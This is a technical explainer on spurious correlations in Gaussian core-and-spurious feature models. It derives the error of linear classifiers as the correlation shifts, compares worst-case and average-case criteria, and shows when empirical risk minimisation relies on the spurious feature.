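# Spurious correlations in Gaussian feature models: when empirical risk minimisation inherits them and how much error follows

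## The Gaussian model of core and spurious features

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the thing to be predicted that holds in the training data but may weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. In a standard example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so an image classifier can reach a low error on such photographs by labelling green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels. A classifier that does this will probably label a cow on a beach as a camel. If every cow is on sand and every camel is on grass, it will get nearly every picture wrong.

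*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this case as a thought experiment, taking the idea from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery and colleagues ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five tags for two photographs of cows by the sea did not include "cow". They did not train a cow-and-camel classifier, though later authors sometimes cite the paper as if they had. Their measured result concerns camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% in pictures from nine other locations in the same region.

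It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, removing most of the scenery, both errors fell (to 8% and 20%), but the second was still more than double the first. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises the same difficulty for CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds need not mean that the model relied on backgrounds, since many errors are confusions between similar classes. An artificial model of the data avoids this problem because whoever writes it down knows which feature is stable.

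### Classifiers, risk and environments

The *label* y is what the classifier has to predict, here +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The *features* are numbers that describe an example, collected in a vector x. A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the total. In symbols, it predicts sign(⟨w, x⟩), where w is the vector of weights and ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Some versions add a constant to the total.

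A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), is a smooth substitute that training algorithms can reduce step by step. It keeps falling as ⟨w, x⟩ moves further to the correct side of zero. The *risk* of a classifier is its average loss over a distribution of examples. With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

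An *environment*, marked e, is one such distribution, such as the data from one hospital, camera, country or period. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment in which 80% of the cows stand on pasture and another, from a different country, in which 90% do. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard way to train, pools the examples from all training environments and picks the weights with the lowest average loss. The difference between the two percentages suggests that the link between cows and pasture is unstable, but pooling discards this evidence because it ignores which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related criticism of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled digits from different writers so that training and test data would look alike, which erased the information about what stays constant from one writer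 to the next.

### The model in symbols

The common model gives each example a label, a *core feature* x_c and a *spurious feature* x_s:

y = +1 or −1, each with probability ½

x_c ~ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I)

x_s ~ N(y θ_e μ_s, σ_s² I)

Here N(m, σ² I) is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ in every direction. Both features may be vectors, and they are independent once the label is fixed. The means μ_c and μ_s and the standard deviations σ_c and σ_s are the same in every environment. Only the *correlation parameter* θ_e, a number between −1 and 1, changes between environments.

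In the cow and camel example, x_c summarises body shape. Cow shapes scatter around μ_c and camel shapes around −μ_c in every country. x_s describes the background, and μ_s points towards green. When θ_e = 1, cow backgrounds centre on full green and camel backgrounds on full sand. When θ_e = 0, both centre on the same neutral point, so the background carries no information about the animal. When θ_e = −1, the association reverses, and cow backgrounds centre on full sand and camel backgrounds on full green.

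*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) uses a parameterisation close to this one, with hospitals as one example of environments. It gives both features the same spread and defines the *robust error* of a classifier as its highest error over all θ from −1 to 1. This differs from the *in-distribution error*, which is the error on fresh data from the training distribution, and from the *out-of-distribution error*, which is the error in one particular environment with another θ.

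*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses a more general model. The two classes need not be equally common, and each environment has its own mean μ_e and spread σ_e for the unstable feature, with no limits on either. Setting μ_e = θ_e μ_s and holding the spread fixed gives back the common model. If a new environment can make the unstable feature's mean arbitrarily large, even a tiny weight on that feature can cause severe errors. When θ is confined to the range from −1 to 1, a small weight does limited damage, and it makes sense to ask how much.

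### Why Gaussians, and what they leave out

The model uses Gaussian features mainly because they make the error easy to calculate. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so the sum a linear classifier computes has a known distribution. The classifier's error is then a single value of the Gaussian tail function Q, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

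Gaussians also make the evidence in each feature easy to write down. Take the logarithm of the odds that an example is a cow, given its shape alone. The two Gaussian densities contribute −‖x_c − μ_c‖²/2σ_c² and +‖x_c + μ_c‖²/2σ_c². The squared terms cancel, which leaves

log-odds from x_c = 2⟨μ_c, x_c⟩ / σ_c²

This is linear in x_c and does not depend on the environment. The best classifier that ignores x_s therefore has weights 2μ_c/σ_c² on the core feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues call it the optimal invariant predictor, and a plainer name is the *core-only classifier*. The same algebra for the spurious feature gives 2θ_e⟨μ_s, x_s⟩/σ_s², which depends on the environment through θ_e.

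That factor can change the prediction a lot. As a made-up example, suppose both features are single numbers with μ_c = μ_s = 1, σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 0.5, and a photograph has x_c = 0.5 and x_s = 0.5. The shape alone gives log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of a cow, in every environment. The background alone gives log-odds of 4θ_e, so the same grass gives a 98% chance of a cow where θ_e = 1 and a 2% chance where θ_e = −1.

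The ratio ‖μ‖/σ, the distance of a feature's mean from zero relative to its spread, measures how well the feature separates the classes. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the square of this ratio, generalised to features whose spread differs by direction, and calls it the Mahalanobis distance. In the simulations of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, the core and spurious features have 100 coordinates each, all with means of +1 or −1, but the core coordinates have variance 100 and the spurious ones variance 1. The squared ratio is then 1 for the core feature and 100 for the spurious one. They deliberately chose a set-up that heavily favours the spurious feature, which matters when interpreting their results.

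Sagawa and colleagues note two ways the model simplifies real data. In the model, cows on sand differ from cows on grass only in the background, whereas real subsets of a dataset can differ in other ways, such as how many labels are wrong. The difficulty of reading a feature also depends only on its noise, whereas recognising a cow's shape may take a far more complicated function of the pixels than recognising green. A third simplification is that the classifier is given its features and doesn't have to learn them.

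Rosenfeld and colleagues deal with part of this last gap. In their version, the classifier sees only a function of the two features, which may be very complicated as long as it is one-to-one. They say that their proofs do not require the class means to be exact opposites, and that the argument for complicated functions would work for any distribution that concentrates tightly around its mean. This gives some reason to think the general picture holds beyond Gaussian features, though the exact error formulas require the total to be Gaussian.

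### The version with groups

Many papers use a second version, in which the background is a yes-or-no matter. Sagawa and colleagues give each example a *spurious attribute* a, equal to +1 or −1, and let the spurious feature follow the attribute:

a = y with probability p, and a = −y with probability 1 − p

x_s ~ N(a μ_s, σ_s² I)

In their simulations, p is the exact share of training examples with a = y. The core feature is as before. Label and attribute together divide the data into four groups. When p is above one half, the two groups with a = y are the *majority groups* and the two with a = −y are the *minority groups*. The *worst-group error* is the highest error on any of the four. Environments in this version differ only in p. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, training with p = 0.9 and testing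 with p = 0.5.

The minority can be very small in practice. The Waterbirds benchmark, which shows waterbirds and landbirds against water and land backgrounds, has 4,795 training images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Change is Hard* that the largest group holds 73% of them and the smallest has only 56 images.

The group version is the first version with θ drawn anew for each example. If θ is the product of the attribute a and the label y, then a = yθ, because y² = 1. So x_s ~ N(yθ μ_s, σ_s² I) as before, but θ is now +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, whatever the label. Its mean is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and since θ² = 1, its variance is 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p). Holstege and colleagues write the mean as ρ_e and use it to measure the correlation in an environment.

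With p = 0.9, for example, θ has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, so the average cow has the same background as in an environment of the first kind with θ_e fixed at 0.8. With θ_e fixed, every cow stands on slightly faded grass (plus noise), whereas with groups, nine cows in ten stand on full grass and the tenth stands on sand. The cows on sand are a distinct set of exceptions, which a large enough model can memorise one by one.

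The version with groups also limits how much evidence a background can give. If one cow in ten stands on sand and one camel in ten on grass, even the clearest grass favours "cow" by at most 9 to 1. In the fixed-θ version, the odds grow without limit as the background gets greener. So a linear classifier, which is optimal when θ is fixed, only approximates the best classifier when there are groups.

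The two measures are still closely related. Examples with a = y are distributed as in an environment with θ = 1, and examples with a = −y as in an environment with θ = −1. By symmetry, a linear classifier without a constant term has the same error on cows and camels in each case, so its worst-group error is the larger of its errors at θ = 1 and θ = −1.

### Two ways to tie a spurious feature to the label

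Both versions generate x_s from the label, so the background holds information about y that the shape lacks. Even with a perfect measurement of x_c, using x_s as well would improve predictions on the training distribution. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the core feature "partially informative" in this case. Their example is a person who relies on the scenery to label a blurred photograph.

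A spurious feature can also correlate with the label only through the core feature. Suppose the person labelling the photographs sees the animal clearly and ignores the grass. Grass still correlates with cows, because cows live on it, but once the animal's shape is known, the grass gives no further information about the label. The core feature is then "fully informative", and Ahuja and colleagues think most datasets with human labels are like this.

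Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a Gaussian model of this second kind. The target is a weighted sum of the core features plus independent noise, and the core and spurious features are jointly Gaussian and correlated. They measure the strength of this correlation by the variance left in the spurious features once the core features are fixed. For handwritten digits whose colour has correlation α with the digit, the remaining variance is 1 − α², which reaches zero when colour and digit always match.

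Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, built small test problems with both kinds of tie. In their cows-and-camels problem, the shape features alone determine the label, but their means are only ±0.01, compared with ±1 for the background features. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, depending on the environment. In another problem, the label is drawn first, and both sets of features scatter around means that depend on it.

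With unlimited data, a learner that minimises average loss benefits from a spurious feature generated from the label, but not from one related to the label only through the core feature. If a trained classifier relies on the second kind anyway, the cause must be the training method or the limited data.

### The word "spurious"

Rosenfeld and colleagues object to calling x_s "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it arises by chance or from a common cause. If the label produces the feature, as a disease produces symptoms, the correlation is real and causal, even though the feature does not cause the label. They complain that machine learning researchers now apply "spurious" to anything that correlates with the label without causing it, and they call x_s "environmental" features instead.

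This is right as a point about statistics, but usage has changed. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%), while 126 (44%) relied on whether a correlation carries over to new data. A correlation can be spurious under either definition without being spurious under the other. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night only because the moon drives both, yet the link is stable and useful for prediction.

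Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, say that a feature carries a spurious correlation if the probability of the label, given the feature's value, depends on the environment. In a chest X-ray, the marks that technicians put on the film are spurious in this sense because each hospital has its own marking habits, while signs of infection caused by lung disease are not. This definition fits the Gaussian model, and "spurious" has this meaning from here on. It applies regardless of the causal structure, and Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their model as purely statistical in slides for a talk on the paper.

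### Other kinds of shift

A change in θ_e differs from *covariate shift* and *label shift*, the two changes in distribution that textbooks treat most often. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) compares the two. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the label given the input stays fixed. A change in θ_e alters that probability, so the same shape on the same grass becomes more or less likely to be a cow. Under label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of features within each class stays fixed. A change in θ_e leaves cows as half of the data but changes their backgrounds.

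The group version is closer to a third pattern, which *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls conditional probability shift. In this pattern, the probability of the label given one attribute changes, but the distribution of the other features given the label and that attribute stays the same. Real benchmarks rarely contain only one of these patterns. Yang and colleagues find that Waterbirds has class imbalance and unevenly represented backgrounds as well as the spurious correlation.

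The contrast with covariate shift also holds only when the features are generated from the label. If the label instead depends on the core feature alone, changing how often each background appears with each shape does not change the probability of the label given the whole input, so the change is a covariate shift in the strict sense.

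## The error of a linear classifier when the correlation changes

A trained linear classifier keeps the same weights in every environment. In the Gaussian model, only θ changes between environments, so the classifier's error is an exact function of θ.

Write w_c for the weights on the core feature and w_s for the weights on the spurious feature. The classifier predicts the sign of its score,

score = ⟨w_c, x_c⟩ + ⟨w_s, x_s⟩

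### Deriving the formula

The classifier makes a mistake when the score and the label y have opposite signs, so the error is the probability that y × score is negative.

The core feature has mean yμ_c, so its part of the score has mean y⟨w_c, μ_c⟩. Multiplying by y removes the label, because y² = 1, and leaves ⟨w_c, μ_c⟩. The same step for the spurious feature leaves θ⟨w_s, μ_s⟩. Call these the core term and the spurious term. The mean of y × score is their sum:

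M(θ) = ⟨w_c, μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w_s, μ_s⟩

The noise does not depend on θ. Each coordinate of x_c has variance σ_c², and a weight multiplies the variance by its own square, so the core feature contributes σ_c²‖w_c‖² and the spurious feature σ_s²‖w_s‖². The two are independent once the label is fixed, so their variances add up. The standard deviation of y × score is

S = √(σ_c²‖w_c‖² + σ_s²‖w_s‖²)

Since y × score is Gaussian, it falls below zero with probability Q(M(θ)/S):

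error(θ) = Q( (⟨w_c, μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w_s, μ_s⟩) / √(σ_c²‖w_c‖² + σ_s²‖w_s‖²) )

Wald and colleagues give the version with equal spreads in *Malign Overfitting*. If σ_c = σ_s = σ and the core term is positive, the formula becomes

error(θ) = Q( (1 + θr) × ⟨w_c, μ_c⟩ / σ‖w‖ ), where r = ⟨w_s, μ_s⟩ / ⟨w_c, μ_c⟩

The ratio r is the spurious feature's contribution to the average score divided by the core feature's contribution when θ = 1. If r is positive, the error rises as θ falls. The error reaches one half at θ = −1/r, where the spurious term cancels the core term, and below that point the classifier is wrong more often than right.

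If r = 0, the error does not depend on θ, so it is the same in every environment. When the spurious feature is a vector, r can be zero even if w_s is not, because w_s can point in a direction along which cow and camel backgrounds have the same average. Such weights still add noise to the score.

A classifier with a constant in its score has a different error on each class. Rosenfeld and colleagues allow one class to be more common than the other, so they write the error as a weighted average of two Gaussian terms, one for each class. The error still depends on the environment in the same way.

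### A worked example

Let both features be single numbers with μ_c = 1, μ_s = 2 and σ_c = σ_s = 1. The means are the ones that Wald and colleagues use in their simulations. Take the weights (1, 2), meaning 1 on the core feature and 2 on the spurious one. These are the best weights for an environment with θ = 1, since each is proportional to its feature's mean divided by its variance. The core term is 1 × 1 = 1, the spurious term is θ × 2 × 2 = 4θ, and S = √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so

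error(θ) = Q( (1 + 4θ) / √5 )

The core-only classifier has weights (1, 0) and an error of Q(1) ≈ 0.159 everywhere. The table adds some classifiers in between.

| Weights (core, spurious) | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0 | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| (1, 0.25) | 0.073 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.233 | 0.314 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.186 | 0.327 | 0.500 |
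| (1, 1) | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.760 |
| (1, 2) | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.327 | 0.673 | 0.910 |

If the classifier with weights (1, 2) was trained on data with θ = 1, its in-distribution error is 0.013. As θ falls, its error rises to equal that of the core-only classifier at θ ≈ 0.31, where 1 + 4θ = √5, and reaches one half at θ = −0.25. The classifier can do badly even without a reversed correlation. At θ = 0, where the background carries no information, its error is about twice that of the core-only classifier because the weight on the background only adds noise.

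Raising the spurious weight from 0 to 0.25 cuts the error at θ = 1 by more than half, from 0.159 to 0.073. Raising it from 1 to 2 cuts that error by only 0.004 but adds 0.15 to the error at θ = −1. Someone who looks only at in-distribution error would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows.

In a more extreme simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the core features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. When they reversed the spurious means, the classifier trained by ERM failed badly. For a single environment with features of these strengths, the formula gives the best in-distribution classifier an error of over 99% after the reversal.

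### Robust error and the range of θ

Since the error moves in only one direction as θ changes, the robust error (the highest for θ from −1 to 1) is always the error at an end of the range, where the spurious term counts fully against the core term:

robust error = Q( (⟨w_c, μ_c⟩ − |⟨w_s, μ_s⟩|) / S )

The error reaches one half when the spurious term is as large as the core term. In the example, this happens when the spurious weight is half the core weight, because the spurious mean is twice the core mean.

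The core-only classifier has the lowest robust error of all linear classifiers. No classifier can beat it at θ = 0, where the background carries no information. Its error is the same at every θ, so no other classifier can have a lower maximum error. Wald and colleagues note that a classifier can minimise robust error only if its weights are orthogonal to μ_s, which is the condition r = 0 above.

This argument requires only that the range include θ = 0. The answer changes if the correlation can weaken but never disappears, for example if θ always lies between 0.5 and 1. A classifier with a positive spurious term then has its highest error at θ = 0.5, so the classifier that is optimal there, with weights (1, 1), has the lowest worst-case error. That error is 0.079, half that of the core-only classifier. Even the weights (1, 2) give an error of at most 0.090 on this range. Ignoring the background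 would be a mistake in this case, although the link is still unstable and the feature is still "spurious".

Once the range includes zero, extending it further leaves the core-only classifier as the best choice but raises the highest error of every classifier with a non-zero spurious term. If θ has no lower limit, then for any positive spurious term M(θ) falls without limit as θ decreases, and the error tends to 1. With a very small spurious weight, θ must fall further before the error becomes large. In the example, a classifier with weights (1, 0.01) passes an error of one half at θ = −50.

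Rosenfeld and colleagues allow shifts of any size. They prove that if the training environments are reasonably similar to one another, the error of the ERM classifier exceeds 0.975 once the spurious means reverse strongly enough. In the formula, an error of 0.975 corresponds to an average score about two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

The claim that a classifier "fails under distribution shift" means little without a stated range of shifts. With weights (1, 2), the highest error is 0.090 if θ stays above 0.5, 0.327 if θ stays above 0, 0.910 if θ can reach −1, and close to 1 if θ can take any value.

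Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, use "robust error" in a stricter sense. An adversary picks the worst value of the spurious feature separately for each example, and the resulting losses are averaged. Because Gaussian backgrounds are unbounded, any classifier that gives the background nonzero weight would have an error rate of 1 under this definition. The definition above is milder because it changes the distribution of backgrounds as a whole.

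### Squared loss

An error rate cannot exceed 1, but other losses have no such limit. The squared loss, (y − score)², is the usual choice when the target is a number, and people sometimes use it for classification too. Because y² = 1, it equals (1 − y × score)², and its average is

average squared loss = (1 − M(θ))² + S²

M(θ) is linear in θ, so the loss is quadratic in θ and grows without limit if the spurious term is not zero.

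Under squared loss, the scale of the weights matters as well as their direction. In the example, the weights with the lowest squared loss at θ = 1 are (1/6, 1/3), which point in the same direction as (1, 2). Their loss is 0.17 at θ = 1, 0.83 at θ = 0 and 2.39 at θ = −1. If θ could reach −3, it would be 8.17. The best core-only predictor has a weight of 1/2 and a loss of 0.5 at every θ. The spurious weight also increases the loss when the correlation becomes much stronger than in training. At θ = 3 the loss is 1.5 because the scores overshoot their targets, although the classification error is practically zero.

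Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, study the same trade in linear regression. In their main example, a hidden variable H raises both the input X and the target Y, and A is +1 or −1 depending on the batch of data:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms are standard normal. Raising X by one raises Y by one, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared loss on the training data, gives 5/3 because a high X tends to come with a high H. The extra 2/3 corresponds to the spurious weight.

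Suppose a new environment replaces A with a constant shift t. By the two equations, the causal coefficient has an expected squared loss of 5 for every t, while least squares has a loss of about 3.22 + 0.44t². Least squares is therefore better when |t| < 2 and worse when |t| > 2.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise, *anchor regression*, which adds a penalty for errors that are predictable from the batch. They prove that the penalised loss equals the worst-case loss over shifts up to a certain size, and that a larger penalty corresponds to larger shifts. For protection up to t = √5 ≈ 2.24, the coefficient in the example is 9/7 and its loss is about 4.02 + 0.08t², which is below the causal coefficient's loss until t reaches about 3.5.

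Least squares, the usual training method, is the solution for shifts no larger than those in the training data, here t between −1 and 1. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) describes this as a natural robustness guarantee for least squares. The guarantee does not extend to larger shifts.

### What it costs to drop the spurious feature

A user who can identify the spurious feature could remove it. In the worked example, this would raise the error about twelvefold, from 0.013 to 0.159, while the correlation holds (θ = 1).

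Coloured MNIST, in which Arjovsky and colleagues tinted the MNIST digits red or green, shows the trade-off on images. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every environment. Colour gives it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, report a test accuracy of 27.9% for ERM and 72.1% for the same kind of network trained on grey digits. The grey network is 44 points more accurate than the ERM network when the colour correlation reverses. When the correlation holds, however, the grey network cannot do much better than 75%, which is less than colour alone would give.

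The accuracy lost by ignoring the spurious feature depends on how noisy the core feature is. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses a Gaussian model in which the core feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 0.15. A classifier that uses only the core feature then has an error of Q(1/0.15), less than one in ten billion, so someone who knew which feature was spurious could ignore it and lose almost no accuracy.

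That holds for the best core-only classifier, which a learner with little data may not find. Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when the core features determine the target exactly. In their simplest example, the core features are z₁ and z₂, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training point has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so it contains no information about z₂. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit this point.

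Without the spurious feature s, the model predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With s, it predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. Removing s reduces the error if α is −2, but increases it if α is near 2, because s then gives z₂ almost the right weight. In experiments on photographs of celebrities and on toxic comments, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy and affected some groups much more than others.

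### Worst case or average case

The choice of weights therefore depends on how much each value of θ should count. One common criterion, the worst case, is to minimise the highest error over the possible environments. Another, the average case, is to assign each environment a probability and minimise the expected error.

Average error and highest error can favour different classifiers, even over the same range of θ. Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The weights (1, 2) then have an average error of 0.117, lower than the core-only classifier's 0.159, but their highest error is 0.327, about twice the core-only classifier's. If θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the average error of the weights (1, 2) rises to 0.385, and the core-only classifier is best by both criteria.

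The main argument for considering the worst case is that a low average error can hide a very high error in one group. Suppose 90% of the animals are in the majority groups (θ = 1) and 10% are in the minority groups (θ = −1). The classifier with weights (1, 2) then has an average error of 0.9 × 0.013 + 0.1 × 0.910 ≈ 0.10. This is lower than the core-only classifier's average error, even though the classifier with weights (1, 2) gets 91% of the minority wrong. Its average error remains lower until the majority's share falls below about 84%. If the minority were the patients of one hospital, few people would accept this as a success. Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue for focusing on the worst case on the practical grounds that ERM already handles expected risk.

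However, a worst-case classifier gives up some accuracy for its protection in every environment, including those where nothing has changed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large and that guarantees against arbitrary shifts are too conservative. Eastwood and colleagues add that the problem has no solution without restrictions on how the environments may differ. The guarantee also covers only the kind of shift that its designer had in mind. In a second example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift affects the hidden variable instead of the input, and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every strength of shift.

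Eastwood and colleagues propose a criterion between the two. The user picks a probability α, and the method minimises the loss that the predictor stays at or below in a fraction α of environments. In the worked example, suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Error rises as θ falls, and 90% of environments have θ above 0.1, so the best weights for α = 0.9 are those for θ = 0.1, which are (1, 0.2). For α = 0.5 they are (1, 1), and as α approaches 1 they approach the core-only weights. In a simulated regression, Eastwood and colleagues also find that a higher α shifts weight from an unstable effect of the target to its stable cause.

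They also tested the method on a benchmark of molecules with more than 40,000 small test environments. ERM had an average loss of 0.051 and a highest loss of 16.04, while their method with α = 0.99 had 0.053 and 7.16. Their method slightly increased the average loss and more than halved the highest loss, though the highest loss was still very bad.

Average-case and quantile criteria both need a probability distribution over environments. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, object that assuming such a distribution reintroduces, at the level of environments, the assumption that training and deployment data come from the same source. This objection seems right when a new hospital may be unlike any in the training data. It is weaker for camera traps, where a biologist may have hundreds of locations to learn from and expects new ones to be similar.

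Singh and colleagues point out that, without a distribution over environments, one classifier is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well in every possible environment. If θ stays above 0.31, the weights (1, 2) beat the core-only classifier everywhere. If θ can fall lower, neither classifier is better in every environment, and more data from the training environment won't help decide between them. They conclude that the choice is a value judgement for the model's user. In their example, an engineer trains a medical model on European data without knowing where doctors will use it. Singh and colleagues propose training a model that leaves the criterion open, so that a doctor who knows where it will be used can choose how cautious it should be.

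## When ERM with unlimited data uses the spurious feature

A classifier trained on too few pictures may rely on backgrounds because of chance patterns in the sample, and more pictures would then help. With unlimited training data, chance patterns play no part, and ERM picks the weights with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. In the Gaussian model these weights have explicit formulas, and the weight on the spurious feature is usually not zero.

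### One training environment

The two features are independent given the label, so the evidence they provide adds up. The log-odds of the label given both features are

log-odds = 2⟨μ_c, x_c⟩ / σ_c² + 2θ⟨μ_s, x_s⟩ / σ_s²

The expected logistic loss is lowest when the score equals the true log-odds. These log-odds are linear in the features, so a linear classifier can match them exactly, and ERM converges to

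w_c = 2μ_c / σ_c² and w_s = 2θμ_s / σ_s²

Each weight is twice the feature's mean divided by its variance. If μ_s is not zero, the spurious weight is zero only when θ is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the same kind of formula for linear mixtures of the two features. They also prove that leaving out an informative feature always raises the expected logistic loss. Using the spurious feature is therefore correct by ERM's own criterion, since no classifier of any kind does better on the training distribution.

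This holds for weak correlations too. Suppose all means and standard deviations are 1 and θ = 0.1. The *relative spurious weight* (the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature) is then also 0.1. Using the background with this weight lowers the training error only from 0.159 to 0.157, and it raises the error under a full reversal (θ = −1) from 0.159 to 0.185. ERM still uses the background because its objective does not include the reversed environment.

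### Several environments pooled

When θ differs between training environments, the log-odds are generally no longer linear, because very green grass is also a sign that the picture comes from an environment with a high θ. The logistic loss then has no simple solution, but the squared loss does. Below, mean(θ) and Var(θ) are the average and variance of θ over the pooled training data, with each environment weighted by its share of the examples.

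Take single-number features with means m_c and m_s. Since y² = 1, the expected squared loss is the average of

(1 − w_c × y x_c − w_s × y x_s)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. This gives two equations, known as the normal equations:

w_c (m_c² + σ_c²) + w_s mean(θ) m_c m_s = m_c

w_c mean(θ) m_c m_s + w_s (σ_s² + [mean(θ)² + Var(θ)] m_s²) = mean(θ) m_s

Let A = w_c m_c + w_s mean(θ) m_s, which is the average of y × score over the training data. Collecting terms turns the equations into

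w_c σ_c² = m_c (1 − A)

w_s (σ_s² + Var(θ) m_s²) = mean(θ) m_s (1 − A)

Dividing the second by the first removes A and leaves the relative spurious weight:

**w_s / w_c = mean(θ) m_s σ_c² / [ m_c (σ_s² + Var(θ) m_s²) ]**

With a single environment, Var(θ) is zero and the formula gives the weights from the last subsection. With several environments, the average correlation replaces θ, and the variation in θ acts like extra noise in the spurious feature.

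The same result holds for vector features if m_c and m_s are the lengths of μ_c and μ_s and the ratio is between the lengths of the two weight vectors. It is a special case of a standard formula in which the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses this formula for the extreme case in which each class appears with only one background in training.

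### When the spurious weight vanishes

One assumption behind this result is that the core feature is noisy. If σ_c = 0, the formula gives a relative spurious weight of zero, however strong the correlation, because the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly. (This case is special under the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum.) Otherwise the relative weight is proportional to σ_c², so doubling σ_c quadruples it. Khani and Liang list this among the known reasons why removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy, since even the optimal model needs the spurious features if the core ones are noisy or not expressive enough.

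The spurious weight is also zero if mean(θ) = 0, including under the logistic loss. At the core-only classifier, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the spurious weight is proportional to mean(θ), so changing this weight from zero can lower the expected loss exactly when the average correlation is nonzero.

The table shows four pairs of equally large training environments, with all means and standard deviations equal to 1.

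| Training values of θ | mean(θ) | Var(θ) | Relative spurious weight | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Replacing one of two identical environments with one where the background carries no information cuts the relative weight from 1 to 0.4. Most of this drop comes from the lower average θ. Two identical environments with θ = 0.5 would give a weight of 0.5, and variation between environments accounts only for the further drop to 0.4.

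Variation in θ matters more when the spurious feature is strong compared with its noise. If m_s is 2 instead of 1, variation halves the relative weight, from 1 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) to 0.5 for the pair (1, 0). If the background has no noise (σ_s = 0), the relative weight is infinite when θ is constant, and only variation in θ keeps it finite.

Small differences between environments may have no effect on the weight ERM gives the spurious feature. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in the other. If the same shares of camels stand on sand, the mean of θ in the version of the model with groups is 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second. Their data, pooled in equal parts, are identical to data from two countries that both have 85%, so ERM gives pasture the same weight in both cases.

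Exact balance is also easily lost. With training values of 1 and −1 but 90% of the examples in the first environment, mean(θ) is 0.8, Var(θ) is 0.36, and the relative weight is 0.59 instead of 0. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove a general result of this kind for linear regression. Their target is a function of the core features plus an error term that correlates with the observed features in at least one environment. ERM finds the core-only predictor only if these correlations, weighted by the environments' shares of the data, cancel exactly. Randomly chosen shares have probability zero of achieving this. If every training environment has a positive θ, as in the example with the two countries, no choice of shares makes them cancel.

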